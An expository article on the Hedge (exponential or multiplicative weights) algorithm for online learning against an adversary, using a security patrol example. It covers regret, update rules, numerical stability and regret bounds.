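# Hedge and exponential weights: choosing repeatedly against an adversary, with security uses

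## The decision problem Hedge solves

Hedge is an algorithm for choosing repeatedly from a fixed list of options when an opponent may control how each option turns out. It keeps a weight for every option, shrinks the weights of options that do badly, and chooses at random in proportion to the weights. Over many rounds, its total loss stays close to that of the single best option for any sequence of outcomes, even one designed to hurt it. It is also called exponential weights or multiplicative weights. It belongs to online learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, sees a result and adjusts, with no separate training phase. People who schedule patrols or place cyber-defences face this kind of problem, because their data come from an opponent who has no reason to keep behaving the same way.

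### Eight zones and one patrol

A defender guards a site of 8 zones with one patrol. Every hour for 10,000 hours, or about fourteen months, the defender sends the patrol to one zone. Each hour is a round, and the number of rounds is the horizon, T, so T = 10,000. The options, here the zones, are called actions (or arms), and K is their number, so K = 8.

In every round each action has a loss, a number between 0 and 1. A zone's loss is 0 if a patrol there would have stopped an intruder in that hour, 1 if it would have met nobody, and in between if it would have arrived late and prevented part of the damage. The reward is 1 minus the loss. In the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), Seldin notes that work on adversaries mostly uses losses, which give tighter and simpler results there, while work on random outcomes mostly uses rewards.

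A defender cannot hope for a small total loss in every case. If no intruder comes all year, every zone has a loss of 1 in every round and no schedule does better than any other. So the theory measures a difference. Write ℓ_t(a) for the loss of action a in round t, and A_t for the action that the learner chose. The regret is

R_T = Σ_t ℓ_t(A_t) − min_a Σ_t ℓ_t(a),

with both sums running over all T rounds. The second term is the total loss of the best fixed action, the one zone in which a permanently parked patrol would have done best on this same sequence of rounds. Suppose that zone is zone 5, with a total loss of 9,200, and that the defender's moving patrol ended with 9,350. The regret is 150, or 0.015 per round. Hours without intruders add 1 to both terms and cancel out. Regret can also be negative, since a patrol that moves at the right moments may beat every parked one.

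A learner is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that regret per round goes to zero (or below) as T grows. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, requires this against every fixed competitor, and the learner need not know which competitor will be best. A learner that stayed 0.015 per round behind zone 5 forever would not be no-regret, even though the gap is small.

Because the learner draws its action at random, most guarantees are for expected regret, the average over the learner's own draws. A defender plays the 10,000 rounds only once, and the regret in that run may be somewhat higher or lower than the average.

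### What each side knows

A round goes as follows.

1. The defender uses the record of past rounds to give each zone a probability, and draws one zone.
2. The adversary sets the losses of all 8 zones without knowing the draw.
3. The defender takes the loss of the zone it patrolled.
4. The defender sees some or all of the losses and adds them to the record.

The order of the first two steps can vary. *Gambling in a rigged casino* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1995) has the adversary move first and the player choose without knowing that move, while Kandasamy's lecture course *CS861* has both move at once. In both versions, the adversary cannot see the learner's current draw, but it may know almost everything else. Kandasamy allows it to know the learner's whole policy. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997),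 which introduced Hedge, allows the losses in a round to depend on the probabilities the learner has just chosen. The theory therefore covers an attacker who has read the defender's patrol software, but not one who learns the current patrol assignment by listening to the dispatch radio.

Freund and Schapire's own version divides a resource among the options instead of drawing one at random. In their example, a gambler who loses at the races decides to let his friends bet for him, and he splits a fixed sum among them in each race according to how well they have been doing. His loss is the average of the friends' losses, weighted by their shares. A defender could divide resources such as analyst hours the same way. A single patrol cannot be in two places, so the shares become the probabilities of sending it to each place, and the weighted average becomes its expected loss.

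The game also has no state. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) describes the classical model as one in which an action affects only the current round's payoff. If visiting zone 3 today makes it safer for a week, the problem is closer to reinforcement learning, which requires planning ahead as well as learning.

Two further features decide which algorithm applies. One is what the learner sees in step 4. Under full-information feedback, it sees the loss of every action, as when cameras record all intrusions and the defender can work out afterwards what a patrol in each zone would have achieved. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the loss of the action it chose. For example, a patrol in zone 2 reports only on that zone, and the defender doesn't learn what happened in the other seven. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler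 learns nothing about a machine he does not play. Seldin's standard example of full information is the stock market, where an investor sees the next day's price of every share, whatever he bought. His standard example of bandit feedback is medical treatment, where a doctor never sees how the same patient would have done on the other drug. Under bandit feedback, unlike full information, the learner must sometimes try actions that look bad, because it has no other way to find out whether they still are, and each trial may add to its loss.

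The other feature is where the losses come from. They may be drawn independently from fixed distributions, or they may be arbitrary. Together the two features give four basic problems.

| | Learner sees all losses | Learner sees only its own loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random source | Easy; the action with the best record will do | Stochastic bandits |
| Arbitrary losses | Hedge | Exp3 |

"Arbitrary" covers two kinds of adversary. An oblivious adversary may know the algorithm, but it fixes all 80,000 losses before the first round. An adaptive adversary chooses each round's losses after seeing where the patrol has been. Auer and colleagues prove their results for the adaptive kind, but they admit that regret then becomes "a bit strange" as a measure. The defender computes zone 5's total from the losses that actually occurred, but if the patrol had stood in zone 5 all year, the attacker would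 have reacted and produced different losses.

### Why a predictable rule fails

The obvious rule, called follow the leader, is to choose the action with the smallest total loss so far. It works well when the losses come from a fixed random source and the learner sees them all, but against arbitrary losses it can fail about as badly as any rule can. Kandasamy's example needs only two zones. In the first round, zone A has a loss of 0.5 and zone B has a loss of 0. After that, B has a loss of 1 in every even round and A has a loss of 1 in every odd round, while the other zone has a loss of 0.

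| Round | Totals before the round (A, B) | Leader | Losses in the round (A, B) | Loss taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | tie | 0.5, 0 | 0.5 or 0 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0 | B | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5, 1 | A | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5, 1 | B | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5, 2 | A | 1, 0 | 1 |

The half point in round 1 keeps the two totals from ever tying. Each zone takes the lead just before its bad round, so the rule sends the patrol there in time to take the loss. Over 10,000 rounds, follow-the-leader loses at least 9,999. A patrol that always stays in zone A loses 4,999.5, and one that always stays in zone B loses 5,000. A defender who chose the zone by coin toss every hour would expect to lose 4,999.75, only 0.25 more than the better zone, without learning anything.

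The sequence is a fixed list, so nobody had to react to the patrol to cause this. Hartline's proof shows that every deterministic rule has the same weakness. An adversary who knows the rule can compute its next choice from the past, then give that choice a loss of 1 and every other action a loss of 0. The learner then loses every round. Since the T choices are split among K actions, at least one action was chosen in at most T/K rounds, and its total loss is at most T/K. With 8 zones and 10,000 rounds, the defender's total loss is 10,000 while some zone's is at most 1,250, so the regret is at least 8,750. The adversary can be oblivious, because it can simulate the whole game beforehand and write down the list of losses.

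Choosing at random isn't enough to keep regret low. Suppose the defender always picks among the 8 zones with equal probability, and intruders come only through zone 5, in every round. The patrol misses them seven times out of eight on average, and its expected regret is again 8,750. The learner has to favour actions that have done well, but not so strongly or abruptly that the adversary can predict its choice. Hedge does this by softening follow the leader. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−η × that action's total loss so far), so a narrow lead shifts the odds only a little.

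The argument against deterministic rules depends on the choice being all or nothing. Orabona opens with a game in which the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1 and its loss is the squared error. Follow the leader then means guessing the average of the past numbers. This rule is deterministic, yet its regret is at most 4 + 4 ln T, or about 41 after 10,000 rounds. It works because the average of t numbers can move only by about 1/t in a round, whereas the patrol under follow the leader jumps from one zone to another on a difference of half a point. Freund and Schapire's gambler does not need randomness either, since he can move his money a little at a time. A defender with only one patrol can avoid sudden jumps by gradually changing the probability of sending it to each zone.

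### Why the benchmark is one fixed action

Comparing a year of decisions with a patrol that never moves may look like a low bar. Why not compare them with the best zone in each round?

Suppose a separate fair coin flip sets the loss of each of the eight zones to 0 or 1 in every round. Over 10,000 rounds, any learner expects to lose 5,000. Somebody who knew the best zone of each round in advance would lose only when all eight coins came up 1, which happens in one round in 256, or about 39 rounds. Every learner therefore has an expected regret of about 4,961 against that standard, so this regret can't distinguish good algorithms from bad ones. The best fixed zone ends with a total loss of about 4,930. It beats 5,000 only by luck, since hindsight picks the luckiest of eight zones. Seldin uses coin-flip losses to show that this advantage grows like the square root of T, so the advantage per round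 goes to zero. A learner can therefore hope to keep up with one fixed action on every sequence, but not with the best action of every round.

Orabona reaches the same benchmark from statistics. If the outcomes came from one fixed distribution, a single choice would be best throughout, and it would be natural to measure a learner against that choice. The theory keeps this measure but drops the assumption that the distribution is fixed or that there is one at all. Orabona concedes that when the sequence of outcomes is arbitrary, it is no longer clear that a single choice is a good competitor for the learner, and later in the book allows competitors that change over time.

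Security planners usually think in mixed strategies, which are fixed probabilities of patrolling each zone. On any given sequence of losses, a mixed strategy's expected loss is a weighted average of the single zones' losses, so it cannot be lower than the loss of the best zone. Freund and Schapire use this fact when they apply Hedge to repeated games. A defender whose total loss is close to that of the best fixed zone therefore also comes close to, or beats, every fixed mixed strategy on the same sequence.

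### Origins, and two parameters that people confuse

The idea of regret is older than Hedge. Orabona traces it to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 proposed judging an action by how far it falls short of the best action for the same state of the world. The name seems to come from John Milnor, and Savage disliked it as "charged with emotion". In 1957 James Hannan applied the idea to repeated games and gave a randomized rule whose average regret approaches zero. *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization* (2014) describes Hannan's framework for sequential decisions as the first that assumed no distribution. In the same decade, David Blackwell studied repeated games whose payoff is a list of numbers instead of a single number, and found the exact condition under which a player can steer the average payoff into a chosen set.

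Computer scientists reached the multiplicative rule through work on prediction. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm predicts yes or no by a weighted vote of "experts" and cuts the weight of each expert who was wrong. Volodya Vovk's aggregating strategies, published in 1990, are closely related. Freund and Schapire presented Hedge in 1995 as a generalization of weighted majority from yes-or-no mistakes to any bounded loss. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, working in game theory, independently found much the same algorithm that year. In November 1995, Auer and colleagues, including Freund and Schapire, published Exp3, which runs Hedge as a subroutine on estimated rewards when the learner sees only the result of its own action.

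Hedge has one parameter to set, the learning rate η, which controls how strongly past losses change the probabilities. Freund and Schapire write it as β = exp(−η), so a β close to 1 means slow learning. Exp3 as first published adds an exploration parameter γ, the share of choices that the algorithm makes uniformly at random so that it keeps trying every action. Plain Hedge doesn't need γ, because with full information the defender learns what happened in zone 7 whether or not the patrol went there. Only algorithms for bandit feedback use γ, and some of those, such as Kandasamy's version, leave it out. Notation also varies. Hartline writes the learning rate as ε and the weights as powers of 1 + ε, which makes η equal to ln(1 + ε) for rewards between 0 and 1. Seldin uses ε for the share of rounds in which a simple bandit rule explores.

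## Running the Hedge update

Hedge stores a numerical weight for each action and repeats the same few operations every round. Suppose cameras cover all 8 of the defender's zones, so the defender has full-information feedback.

1. Before the first round, give every zone a positive starting weight w_1(a). If there is no reason to favour any zone, make the weights equal.
2. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights. The results are this round's probabilities, p_t(a).
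3. Draw one zone with those probabilities and send the patrol there.
4. Observe the loss ℓ_t(a) of every zone, including the seven that had no patrol.
5. Multiply each zone's weight by a factor that gets smaller as the zone's loss gets larger, then return to step 2.

Freund and Schapire choose a number β between 0 and 1 and use β to the power of the loss as the factor:

w_{t+1}(a) = w_t(a) · β^{ℓ_t(a)}.

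A zone with a loss of 0 keeps its weight, and a zone with a loss of 1 has its weight multiplied by β. Most later authors write the factor as exp(−η ℓ_t(a)), where η is the learning rate. The two forms are equivalent when β = exp(−η), since then β^ℓ = exp(−ηℓ). For example, an η of 0.5 corresponds to a β of about 0.607, and a β of 0.9 corresponds to an η of about 0.105.

Step 5 applies to every zone, not just the one the patrol visited. Updating only the visited zone gives a different and poor algorithm, since the zones visited most often lose weight simply for being visited.

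### Three rounds by hand

This example uses three zones and η = 0.5. In *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) start every weight at 1 instead of 1/K. This makes the arithmetic easier and leaves the probabilities unchanged, since step 2 divides by the sum of the weights.

In the first round, each zone has a probability of 1/3. The losses are 1, 0 and 0.5, so the weights become exp(−0.5) = 0.6065, exp(0) = 1 and exp(−0.25) = 0.7788. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.3853, gives the probabilities for round 2.

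| Round | Probabilities | Losses | Total losses after the round | Weights after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3333, 0.3333, 0.3333 | 1, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.6065, 1, 0.7788 |
| 2 | 0.2543, 0.4192, 0.3265 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.6065, 0.6065, 0.6065 |
| 3 | 0.3333, 0.3333, 0.3333 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 0.6065, 0.3679, 0.3679 |
| 4 | 0.4519, 0.2741, 0.2741 | | | |

After round 2 the probabilities are uniform again. The three zones took their losses in different rounds and in different amounts, but each has lost 1 in total. Multiplying the factors together shows why this is enough. If L_t(a) is zone a's total loss after t rounds, then

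w_{t+1}(a) = w_1(a) · exp(−η L_t(a)).

The order of the losses does not affect the weights, so a program can store 8 running totals and compute the weights from them on demand. If the footage from zone 6 arrives two days late, adding its losses then gives the same weights as prompt delivery would have, although the 48 draws in between were made without them. A loss from the first day also counts as much as one from the last hour, which is a drawback when intruders change their habits.

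With equal starting weights, the ratio of two zones' probabilities is exp(−η × the difference between their total losses). Adding the same amount to every zone's loss in a round therefore doesn't change the probabilities. In an hour without intruders, every zone has a loss of 1, so the update correctly leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Some programs use a straight-line factor instead. The main algorithm in Arora and colleagues' survey multiplies each weight by 1 − ηℓ, and they treat Hedge as a close variant. Freund and Schapire show that their analysis also covers, with minor changes, any factor between β^ℓ and 1 − (1 − β)ℓ. At β = 0.607, those limits are 0.779 and 0.803 for a loss of 0.5, and they coincide for losses of 0 and 1. If every loss is 0 or 1, the straight-line rule with a rate of 0.393 is therefore identical to Hedge with η = 0.5. With fractional losses, rebuilding the weights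 from running totals requires the exponential form, because the straight-line rule does not depend on totals alone. Under that rule, two losses of 0.5 multiply a weight by 0.803² = 0.645, while a single loss of 1 multiplies it by 0.607.

### Starting weights as a prior

Equal starting weights suit a defender who knows nothing about the zones, but one who has last year's incident reports may want to use them to set unequal weights. Freund and Schapire allow any starting weights and compare them to a "prior" over the actions. Their guarantee is strongest for the actions that start with the most weight, so unequal weights can help or hurt, depending on how well the defender guesses.

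A starting weight is a head start measured in losses. Suppose the defender gives zone 5 a weight of 0.3 and the other seven zones 0.1 each. Since 0.3/0.1 = 3, zone 5 starts as if every other zone had already lost ln(3)/η more than it had. With η = 0.5, this head start is only 2.2, and a few bad hours erase it. With η = 0.04, a more sensible value for a game of 10,000 rounds, it is about 27, so the same prior takes much longer to overcome when the learning rate is low.

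Every zone that might matter should start with a weight above 0. The update multiplies each weight, so a weight of 0 stays at 0, and the zone would be left out of the rota for all 10,000 rounds, however well a patrol there would have done.

Weights saved during a run can also serve as starting weights. If the server fails after round 4,000, the defender can reload the saved weights and continue, because the update uses nothing else from the past.

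### Putting payoffs on one scale

Real outcomes rarely come as numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the defender counts a stopped intruder as a gain of £200, a missed one as a loss of £600, and a quiet hour as £0. If payoffs always lie between a minimum m and a maximum M, then

loss = (M − payoff) / (M − m)

puts them on the right scale. Here the range is £800, so a stopped intruder gives a loss of 0, a missed one a loss of 1, and a quiet hour a loss of 0.25 in every zone. To turn regret back into money, multiply it by the range: a regret of 150 is £120,000.

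If the losses are left in pounds and η = 0.04, a single £800 intrusion through zone 3 changes that zone's weight relative to the others by a factor of exp(0.04 × 800) = exp(32), or about 80 trillion. From then on, Hedge behaves almost exactly like follow the leader. With losses rescaled to the 0-to-1 range, the factor is only exp(0.04), about 1.04.

Some authors put the range into the formula and leave the payoffs as they are. Hartline divides each total payoff in the exponent by h, the upper limit on one round's payoff. Nikolaou and Terzi (2026), in *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback*, keep rewards between 0 and B and make the learning rate inversely proportional to B. Either way, the probabilities are the same as with rescaled payoffs and an unscaled rate. A program that rescales the payoffs and also puts the range into the formula divides by the range twice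 and will learn far too slowly.

The same M and m must apply to every zone and every round. Rescaling each hour's payoffs to fill the whole range would make a stolen bicycle count as much as a stolen server. Rescaling each zone by its own range would also make stopping an intruder in the car park count as much as stopping one in the data centre.

Very unequal stakes pose a problem, though. Orabona gives the example of one option whose losses stay within 0.1 of zero and another whose losses run from −100 to 100. Hedge's guarantee then depends on the larger range, even when the option with the smaller range is best. He describes a modified algorithm that takes a known range c(a) for each action, adds a small correction to each loss, and divides the exponent by c(a). Its guarantee relative to any given action depends on that action's range. However, the defender must know each zone's range in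 advance and can no longer compute the probabilities by simply dividing by the sum.

Using gains instead of losses only changes the sign. If the reward is r = 1 − ℓ, then exp(−ηℓ) = exp(−η) · exp(ηr). The first factor is the same for all zones, so it cancels in step 2, and multiplying weights by exp(ηr) gives the same probabilities. In Hartline's worked example, a weight doubles each time its action earns a payoff of 1, which corresponds to η = ln 2, or about 0.69. With the straight-line rule, gains and losses can give different probabilities, because the ratio of 1 + ηr to 1 − η(1 − r) depends on r.

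### Splitting, sampling or averaging

The probabilities in step 2 can be used to split a resource, such as analyst hours, across the zones or to draw one zone at random. In round 2 of the example, the split has a loss of 0.2543 × 0 + 0.4192 × 1 + 0.3265 × 0.5 = 0.5825. Sending a single patrol to a randomly drawn zone gives a loss of 0, 1 or 0.5, which averages 0.5825. Orabona uses this equality to extend guarantees for the split to the random draw.

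When the decision is a number, a third option is to use a weighted average. Suppose eight analysts each recommend an alarm threshold every morning, and the loss is the squared distance from the threshold that would have been best that day. Freund and Schapire treat the analysts as the actions and set the threshold to the weighted average of their recommendations, with no random draw. If two equally weighted analysts recommend 0.2 and 0.8 on a day when 0.5 was best, each has a squared error of 0.09, and the average of their recommendations has none. The loss of the average is never more than the analysts' weighted average loss if the loss is convex, meaning that the loss at a point between two recommendations is never above the straight line joining their losses. Averaging does not work for choosing a zone to patrol, because a patrol halfway between zones 2 and 6 protects neither.

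### Keeping the numbers within range

Weights shrink exponentially, and computers cannot store arbitrarily small numbers. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, list the limits. In single precision the exponential of anything below about −103 becomes 0, and in double precision the limit is about −744. (Softmax is the usual name for the operation in step 2 when the weights are exponentials.)

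After 10,000 rounds with η = 0.04, the defender's best zone, zone 5, has a total loss of 9,200 and a weight of exp(−368). Double precision can hold that number, but in single precision all eight weights are 0 and step 2 divides 0 by 0. With η = 0.5, double precision also fails once every zone's total loss has passed about 1,490. Dividing the stored weights by their sum after every round prevents the division by zero, but a zone whose total loss is far enough above the best zone's still gets a stored weight of exactly 0. Its weight then stays 0 even if it has the smallest losses from then on.

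The cure is to store logarithms and subtract the largest before taking exponentials.

1. Compute s(a) = ln w_1(a) − η L(a) for every zone.
2. Find the largest of these, s_max.
3. Compute v(a) = exp(s(a) − s_max).
4. Divide each v(a) by the sum of all of them.

Subtracting s_max from every logarithm multiplies every weight by the same number, so the probabilities do not change. If zone 2 has a total loss of 9,300, the two logarithms are −368 and −372. After the subtraction they are 0 and −4, and their exponentials are 1 and 0.018. The largest exponential is always 1, so overflow and division by zero cannot occur. A smaller one may still underflow to 0, but only if it is negligible next to 1, and the zone's logarithm remains available for the next round.

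Blanchard and colleagues checked whether the subtraction adds rounding error and found the result about as accurate as the direct formula. They advise against the popular shortcut of computing exp(s(a) − ln Σ exp(s)) to avoid the division. Its error bound grows with the size of the exponents, and it was typically less accurate in their experiments. For exponents in the thousands, the bound on relative error is a few parts in ten thousand in single precision. In double precision, the errors are far too small to affect a patrol.

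### Why the factor is exponential

Many other factors would also shrink the weights of bad zones, but the exponential factor gives the exact solution to the natural problem of finding probabilities that would have done well on past losses without moving too far from the starting distribution.

To measure "too far", Hedge uses relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a distribution p and a starting distribution q it is

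RE(p‖q) = Σ_a p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)).

It is 0 when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. The problem is then to choose the p that minimises

F(p) = Σ_a p(a) L(a) + (1/η) RE(p‖q).

The first term is the loss that p would have had over all past rounds, and the second is the penalty for leaving q. To solve it, write down Hedge's distribution,

h(a) = q(a) exp(−η L(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ_b q(b) exp(−η L(b)).

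Taking logarithms and rearranging gives L(a) = (1/η)[ln q(a) − ln h(a) − ln Z]. Put this into F. The terms in ln q(a) cancel, and what remains is

F(p) = (1/η) RE(p‖h) − (1/η) ln Z.

Z does not depend on p, and the relative entropy reaches its minimum of 0 only when p = h, so Hedge's distribution is the only minimiser.

The first round of the example shows the trade-off in numbers. The total losses are 1, 0 and 0.5, and 1/η is 2.

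| Choice for round 2 | Past loss | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay uniform | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hedge | 0.4175 | 0.0410 | 0.4585 |
| Zone 2 only (follow the leader) | 0 | 2.1972 | 2.1972 |

A very large η makes the penalty negligible, so the solution approaches follow the leader, while a very small η keeps the patrol close to its starting distribution. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) classifies exponential weights as a case of "follow the regularised leader", with negative entropy as the regulariser, or penalty. When q is uniform, relative entropy and negative entropy differ only by the constant ln K, so they lead to the same choice.

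Orabona derives the update one round at a time. The learner minimises the latest round's loss plus a penalty for leaving its current distribution, and the same algebra gives p_{t+1}(a) proportional to p_t(a) exp(−η ℓ_t(a)). With a fixed η, this version and the one based on total losses agree in every round. If η changes during the run, they differ, because the version based on totals applies the current rate to all past losses, while the one-round version leaves each loss multiplied by the rate used in its own round. Orabona warns that the usual guarantee for the one-round version becomes vacuous when η varies, whereas the version based on totals can be repaired. A defender who plans to adjust η should therefore store total losses and recompute the weights from them.

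Changing the penalty changes the algorithm. For example, using squared distance instead of relative entropy gives a form of gradient descent, which subtracts from the probabilities instead of multiplying them and can push some of them to exactly 0. Its worst-case guarantee grows with √K, while Hedge's grows with √(ln K). The difference is small for 8 zones but large for 8,000 network addresses.

The penalty also shows how to handle restrictions on the schedule. Suppose each of the three zones must get at least 30% of the patrols. Arora and colleagues handle such rules by updating as usual, then moving to the permitted distribution with the smallest relative entropy from the result. After round 3, the update gives 0.4519, 0.2741 and 0.2741, which the correction changes to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The next update starts from these corrected probabilities, so the defender must store them because they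 can't be rebuilt from total losses alone. The benchmark becomes the best fixed distribution that the rules permit, since patrolling only one zone all year would break them.

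## What the regret bound guarantees

If Hedge runs with a fixed learning rate η on losses between 0 and 1, its expected regret after T rounds is at most

ln K / η + ηT/8.

With the best choice of η, this bound becomes √(T ln K / 2). For the defender's 8 zones and 10,000 rounds, that is about 102, or roughly 0.01 per round, whatever the intruders do. If one unit of loss is £800, the range in the earlier money example, the bound is about £82,000 over fourteen months.

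### Tracking the total weight

The proof tracks the sum of all the weights. Each loss Hedge takes shrinks this sum, but the sum cannot fall below the weight of the best action, which is one of its terms. So Hedge cannot lose much more than the best action does.

Every weight starts at 1. Let W_t be the sum of the weights after t rounds, so W_0 = K. Let m_t = Σ_a p_t(a) ℓ_t(a) be Hedge's expected loss in round t, M the sum of m_t over all T rounds, and L* the total loss of the best fixed action.

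1. In round t the update multiplies each weight by exp(−η ℓ_t(a)). Since p_t(a) is action a's share of the total, the total changes by the average factor: W_t / W_{t−1} = Σ_a p_t(a) exp(−η ℓ_t(a)).
2. Hoeffding's lemma limits that average. For any random X between 0 and 1, the mean of exp(−ηX) is at most exp(−η × mean of X + η²/8). Taking X to be the loss of the randomly drawn action gives W_t ≤ W_{t−1} exp(−η m_t + η²/8).
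3. Multiplying over all rounds gives W_T ≤ K exp(−ηM + η²T/8).
4. The best action ends with a weight of exp(−ηL*), and no weight is negative, so W_T ≥ exp(−ηL*).
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give exp(−ηL*) ≤ K exp(−ηM + η²T/8). Taking logarithms and dividing by η leaves M − L* ≤ ln K/η + ηT/8.

The proof works however the adversary picks the losses. Step 1 uses only the probabilities and losses that actually occurred, so it would hold even if the adversary saw p_t before picking the losses.

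The 8 in Hoeffding's lemma comes from a bound on a variance. Let g(s) be the logarithm of the mean of exp(−sX), where X lies between 0 and 1. Then g(0) = 0, the slope of g at 0 is minus the mean of X, and the second derivative of g at any s is the variance of X after reweighting its probabilities by exp(−sX). Since X is always within 1/2 of 1/2, this variance is at most 1/4. Therefore g(η) is at most η²/8 above the tangent to g at 0, which is the bound the lemma states.

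The three-zone example from the previous section, with η = 0.5, shows the total weight staying between its two limits.

| Round | Hedge's expected loss so far | Lower limit: best zone's weight | Total weight | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 2.385 | 2.411 |
| 2 | 1.082 | 0.607 | 1.820 | 1.859 |
| 3 | 1.749 | 0.607 | 1.342 | 1.374 |

The upper limit is close throughout. The lower limit is loose, because after three rounds the other two zones still hold more than half the weight. The regret at that point is 0.749 and the bound is 2.385.

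### What each term pays for

The term ln K/η comes from not knowing at the start which action will turn out best. Step 4 discards every weight except the best action's, which began as 1/K of the total. If that action begins with a larger share w, the same proof gives ln(1/w) in place of ln K. For the defender who gave zone 5 a starting weight of 0.3 and every other zone 0.1, with η = 0.04, the bound on regret against zone 5 falls from 102 to 80, while the bound against any other zone rises only to 108. Freund and Schapire also extend the argument to groups of good actions. If four of the eight zones all finish with a total loss of at most L, then ln 2 replaces ln 8 in the bound on how far Hedge's loss can exceed L.

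The regret bound depends on the number of actions, K, only through its logarithm, so it stays useful for long lists of actions. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is 102 for 8 actions and 212 for 8,000.

The term ηT/8 arises because the defender must choose before seeing the losses. Hedge shifts its probabilities towards actions that have done well, and the adversary can make those actions do badly next. A higher η makes each shift larger and increases the loss it can cause. The variance argument also shows that a round adds nothing to this term if every zone has the same loss, since the variance is then zero. So T need only count the rounds in which the zones' losses differ. Suppose intruders come in 1,000 of the 10,000 hours and every zone has a loss of 1 in the quiet hours. With η = 0.041, the bound is then 56 instead of 102. A defender who had known the number of busy hours in advance could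 have chosen a higher η and reduced the bound to 32.

Raising η shrinks one term and enlarges the other, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, at η = √(8 ln K/T). For the defender, this gives η = 0.041 and makes each term 51. This formula is still the textbook choice. For example, *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (2026) uses it with Hedge on a quite different problem in learning theory. Choosing η without knowing T is a separate problem.

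An adversary can make Hedge pay both terms almost in full. *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (2016), by Nick Gravin, Yuval Peres and Balasubramanian Sivan, proves that for every even K the worst-case regret of Hedge really does approach √(T ln K/2) as T grows, whether η is fixed or decreases over time. Their adversary plays a loop followed by a straight line. For the defender's zones it could work like this:

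- **Loop, 9,700 rounds.** Zones 1 to 4 have a loss of 1 in odd rounds, zones 5 to 8 have a loss of 1 in even rounds, and all other losses are 0. Before an odd round all totals are level, so Hedge expects to lose 0.5. Before an even round zones 5 to 8 are ahead by one loss, so Hedge leans slightly towards them and expects to lose about 0.5 + η/4. That is η/4 of regret for every two rounds, or η/8 per round.
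- **Straight line, 300 rounds.** Zone 1 now has a loss of 0 in every round and the other seven have a loss of 1. Hedge starts with a probability of 1/8 on zone 1 and loses about ln K/η while it moves the rest there.

With η = 0.041, the loop adds 49.4 to the regret and the straight line adds 51.4, for a total of about 101 against a bound of 102. The loop is a milder form of the sequence that defeated follow the leader, where each switch added a whole loss instead of about a hundredth of one. Because the regret comes so close to the bound, a sharper proof could not lower Hedge's guarantee by much. Any substantial improvement needs a different algorithm or an easier sequence.

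### The 1997 bound and actions that rarely lose

Freund and Schapire tracked the same total weight but used a different inequality in step 2. The curve β^ℓ lies below the straight line 1 − (1 − β)ℓ for losses between 0 and 1, so

W_t ≤ W_{t−1} (1 − (1 − β) m_t) ≤ W_{t−1} exp(−(1 − β) m_t).

There is no fixed charge per round here. A round in which Hedge expects no loss adds nothing to the bound. The remaining steps are as before and give

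M ≤ (L* ln(1/β) + ln K) / (1 − β).

Suppose the defender knows in advance that the best action's total loss will be at most some number L̃. Setting β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln K/L̃)) then gives

M ≤ L* + √(2 L̃ ln K) + ln K.

A defender with no such knowledge can use L̃ = T, since no action can lose more than 1 per round. The regret bound is then 206, twice the Hoeffding figure. The difference comes partly from the proof and partly from the η used. The 1997 formula sets β to 0.980, which makes η 0.020, half the Hoeffding value. With that lower rate, the Hoeffding argument guarantees that Hedge's regret is at most 128. Seldin teaches a third version, which replaces the exponential with a quadratic and gives a bound of √(2T ln K), or 204, and leaves the sharper constant as an exercise.

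The 1997 bound is the better one when the best action seldom loses.

| Best action's total loss is at most | 1997 bound on regret | Hoeffding bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 206 | 102 |
| 5,000 | 146 | 102 |
| 2,400 | 102 | 102 |
| 1,000 | 67 | 102 |
| 100 | 22 | 102 |
| 0 | 2 | 102 |

For small η, the 1997 argument adds about η/2 to the bound for each unit of the best action's loss, while the Hoeffding argument adds η/8 for each round. The 1997 term is smaller when the best action loses less than about a quarter of the time. In the last row β is 0, so Hedge permanently drops an action after its first full loss and chooses evenly among the rest. If an adversary eliminates seven of the eight zones one by one, Hedge's expected total loss is 1/8 + 1/7 + … + 1/2, or 1.72, a little under the bound of ln 8 = 2.08.

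For patrols, this advantage depends on how the defender scores a quiet hour, one in which no intruder comes. Suppose again that intruders come in 1,000 hours and that a patrol parked in zone 5 would have stopped them in 800. If every quiet hour counts as a loss of 1 in every zone, zone 5's total loss is 9,200, and the 1997 bound with L̃ = 9,200 is 198. If quiet hours count as 0 instead, the regret of any schedule stays the same, but zone 5's total falls to 200, and the bound with L̃ = 200 is 31. To use this smaller bound, the defender must know before the first round that some zone's total loss will be at most 200.

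Freund and Schapire's bound has the form M ≤ c L* + a ln K, with c = ln(1/β)/(1 − β) and a = 1/(1 − β). Using results of Volodya Vovk, they also prove that no algorithm can have smaller values of both c and a if its bound must hold for every number of actions and every sequence.

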